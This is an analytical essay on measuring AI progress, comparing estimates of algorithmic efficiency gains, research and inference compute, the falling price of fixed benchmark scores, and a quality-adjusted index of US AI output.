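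Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls depend heavily on the starting model. Llama 3.1 405B scored 127.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Eight months later, an updated DeepSeek-V3 scored 136.5 with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies a fall of more than 30-fold a year. But GPT-4 had already scored 125.8 in March 2023 with perhaps half of Llama's compute. Measured from GPT-4, the compute needed fell about sixfold in two years, or 2.4-fold a year. Both rates would be higher if they accounted for DeepSeek-V3's better score.

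A small-scale experiment gives a lower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of publicly known methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP per run, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

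The next table combines each estimate with fivefold yearly growth in physical compute. Methods' share is calculated on a logarithmic scale.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute per year | Methods' share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.9× | 9× | 28% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 15× | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 30× | 53% |
| MIRI, catch-up | 16–60× | 80–300× | 63–72% |

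Over three years, annual efficiency gains of threefold and sixfold produce estimates of effective compute that differ by a factor of eight. An estimate of effective compute is therefore much less certain than the physical compute it is based on, and it is of little use without the efficiency estimate used to calculate it.

### Progress in methods also needs compute

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. In the table, algorithmic progress contributes more than half of the growth only if efficiency rises more than fivefold a year. This threshold is lower for a company whose training compute grows more slowly. If its compute doubled each year, a threefold annual gain in efficiency would supply 61% of the growth.

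Kaplan's statement is therefore compatible with both the 2024 and 2025 estimates. It is based on Anthropic's own records, and the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the statement may not apply to other companies. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish expects progress could speed up even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

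Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers have to test new methods, and most of the tests fail.

METR's review of Anthropic shows why compute for final training runs and compute for experiments need separate figures. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

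Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this share is too high, because researchers who work faster with AI also need more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a simple model:

pace of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, four times as much research compute would make progress 1.9 times as fast with no extra labour. Tadepalli's estimate of AI's own share falls below 50% once growth in research compute is included. The exponents are uncertain, but Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on this particular formula.

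*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also assumes that investment in compute leads to better algorithms. The length of tasks that AI models can complete and the compute used both grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025. In the paper's model, this makes growth in task length proportional to growth in compute. A slowdown in compute would then slow progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and through fewer improvements in methods.

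Some methods also work well only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute each model then needed. The improvements they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature explained less than a further tenfold gain.

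Much of the rest came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, with transformers. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. The researchers extrapolated to 2023 compute levels and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters and data together made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

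This is a long extrapolation, since the largest models in these scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters. If it is right, part of the progress attributed to better methods appeared only because developers had more physical compute. Multiplying physical compute by a fixed yearly efficiency gain would then overstate what a developer with a small or frozen compute budget could achieve.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the problem is smaller for estimates made inside AI companies. Davidson guesses that these companies compare new methods with recent ones every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so most of the measured gain would come from the methods themselves. The companies have not published the data needed to check this.

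### Compute spent when a model is used

A developer or user can also raise a model's score by letting it reason for longer before it answers. At about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a model with 37 billion active parameters would use 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP to generate 500 tokens and 7.4 × 10^14 to generate 10,000. The longer output takes 20 times as much compute, but the model's training compute stays the same.

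Training loss doesn't capture this gain. Kaplan published the following figures, which use Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. They come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores well below o1 and o3, which are reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adds to training compute, and the long reasoning it teaches adds to inference compute, so the 22-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of inference compute. Testing one trained model with several limits on its reasoning would isolate it.

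The same problem affects longer trends. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pre-training loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The ECI score rose from 126 to 152 over the same period. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress until late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, although a change in how the models divide text into tokens may distort the comparison. OpenAI's pre-training began improving again with GPT-5.3.

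ECI scores also depend on how much compute a model uses when it runs. Epoch AI's table lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning and GPT-5 at its "high" setting. If developers raise the reasoning budget from one generation to the next, a plot of ECI against training compute will show the resulting gain as if it came from training.

### The price of a fixed score

Another way to measure progress is to ask how much users pay for a given level of performance. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens that models used on a benchmark by the price per token. This captures the extra cost of long reasoning, which a price per token misses. They then fitted

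log price = b₀ + b₁ × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + b₂ × time

The coefficient b₂ gives the change in price at a fixed score. The main estimate includes only models that no earlier model beat on both price and score. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year on benchmarks for science knowledge and mathematics. The result for software engineering was similar but much less certain, because the researchers had prices for only 19 models.

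Cheaper chips, better methods and lower profit margins could all have contributed to the price decline. To isolate the effect of better methods, the researchers looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computing. They then divided the price decline by the improvement in hardware prices. The remaining gain, about threefold a year, matches the 2024 estimate for training, but it refers to the computation needed to run a model at a given level of capability.

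The rate at which prices fall also depends on the level of performance. On one science benchmark, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. A company that always uses the best model can therefore pay more over time, even as the price of last year's performance falls.

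### Quality-adjusted AI output

Korinek and McKelvey apply a similar idea to the whole US AI industry. Their estimates of spending and computing capacity treat an hour on a given chip as the same product every year, although better models get more out of it. To allow for this, they built a price index for using models at constant quality:

1. They sorted models into tiers by benchmark performance and tracked the lowest price per million prompt tokens in each tier on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.
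2. They compared prices in neighbouring months with a Fisher index and chained the results. A new top tier entered the index only in its second month. Prices fell 97% a year, so a dollar bought about 35 times as many tokens of the same quality.
3. Models' answers to benchmark questions had become 2.2 times as long each year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives a 16-fold gain per dollar, or a price decline of 94% a year.

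Spending on inference grew about 2.4-fold a year, so quality-adjusted inference output grew about 39-fold. The training estimate combines the growth in computing capacity with the threefold efficiency gain from the 2024 study, giving growth of about 8.8-fold. The average of the two is 24-fold, assuming that inference and training each receive half of the compute. The published figures are increases of 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025.

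These totals depend on the method. A Fisher index of inference and training, with the same equal shares, would give 18.5-fold growth, or an increase of about 1,750%. Replacing the 16-fold yearly price decline with the five- to tenfold decline from *The Price of Progress* would reduce the simple average to between 11-fold and 17-fold. Output would still grow much faster than spending or physical compute.

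A more basic objection is that benchmark gains are not the same as economic value. If a company spends $100 on AI summaries in each of two years and the price falls 16-fold between them, the index shows 16 times as much output in the second year, but the company may have little use for the additional summaries. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge this gap and add that people often use powerful models for simple tasks or for tasks with little benefit. The index could also understate economic value, because recorded prices miss much of what users gain from free services and from abilities that no earlier model had.

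Korinek and McKelvey's broader measure, "AI GDP", shows how much quality-adjusted volume can differ from value. It counts AI services and investment in new models, minus inputs such as electricity and labour. In 2025 it came to $251 billion at that year's prices and $31 trillion at 2023 prices, which is about as much as the US economy produces in a year. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so the $31 trillion is not an estimate of what AI was worth. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the quality gains would have added at most two percentage points to US growth in 2024 and four in 2025 if they had passed directly into final goods and services.
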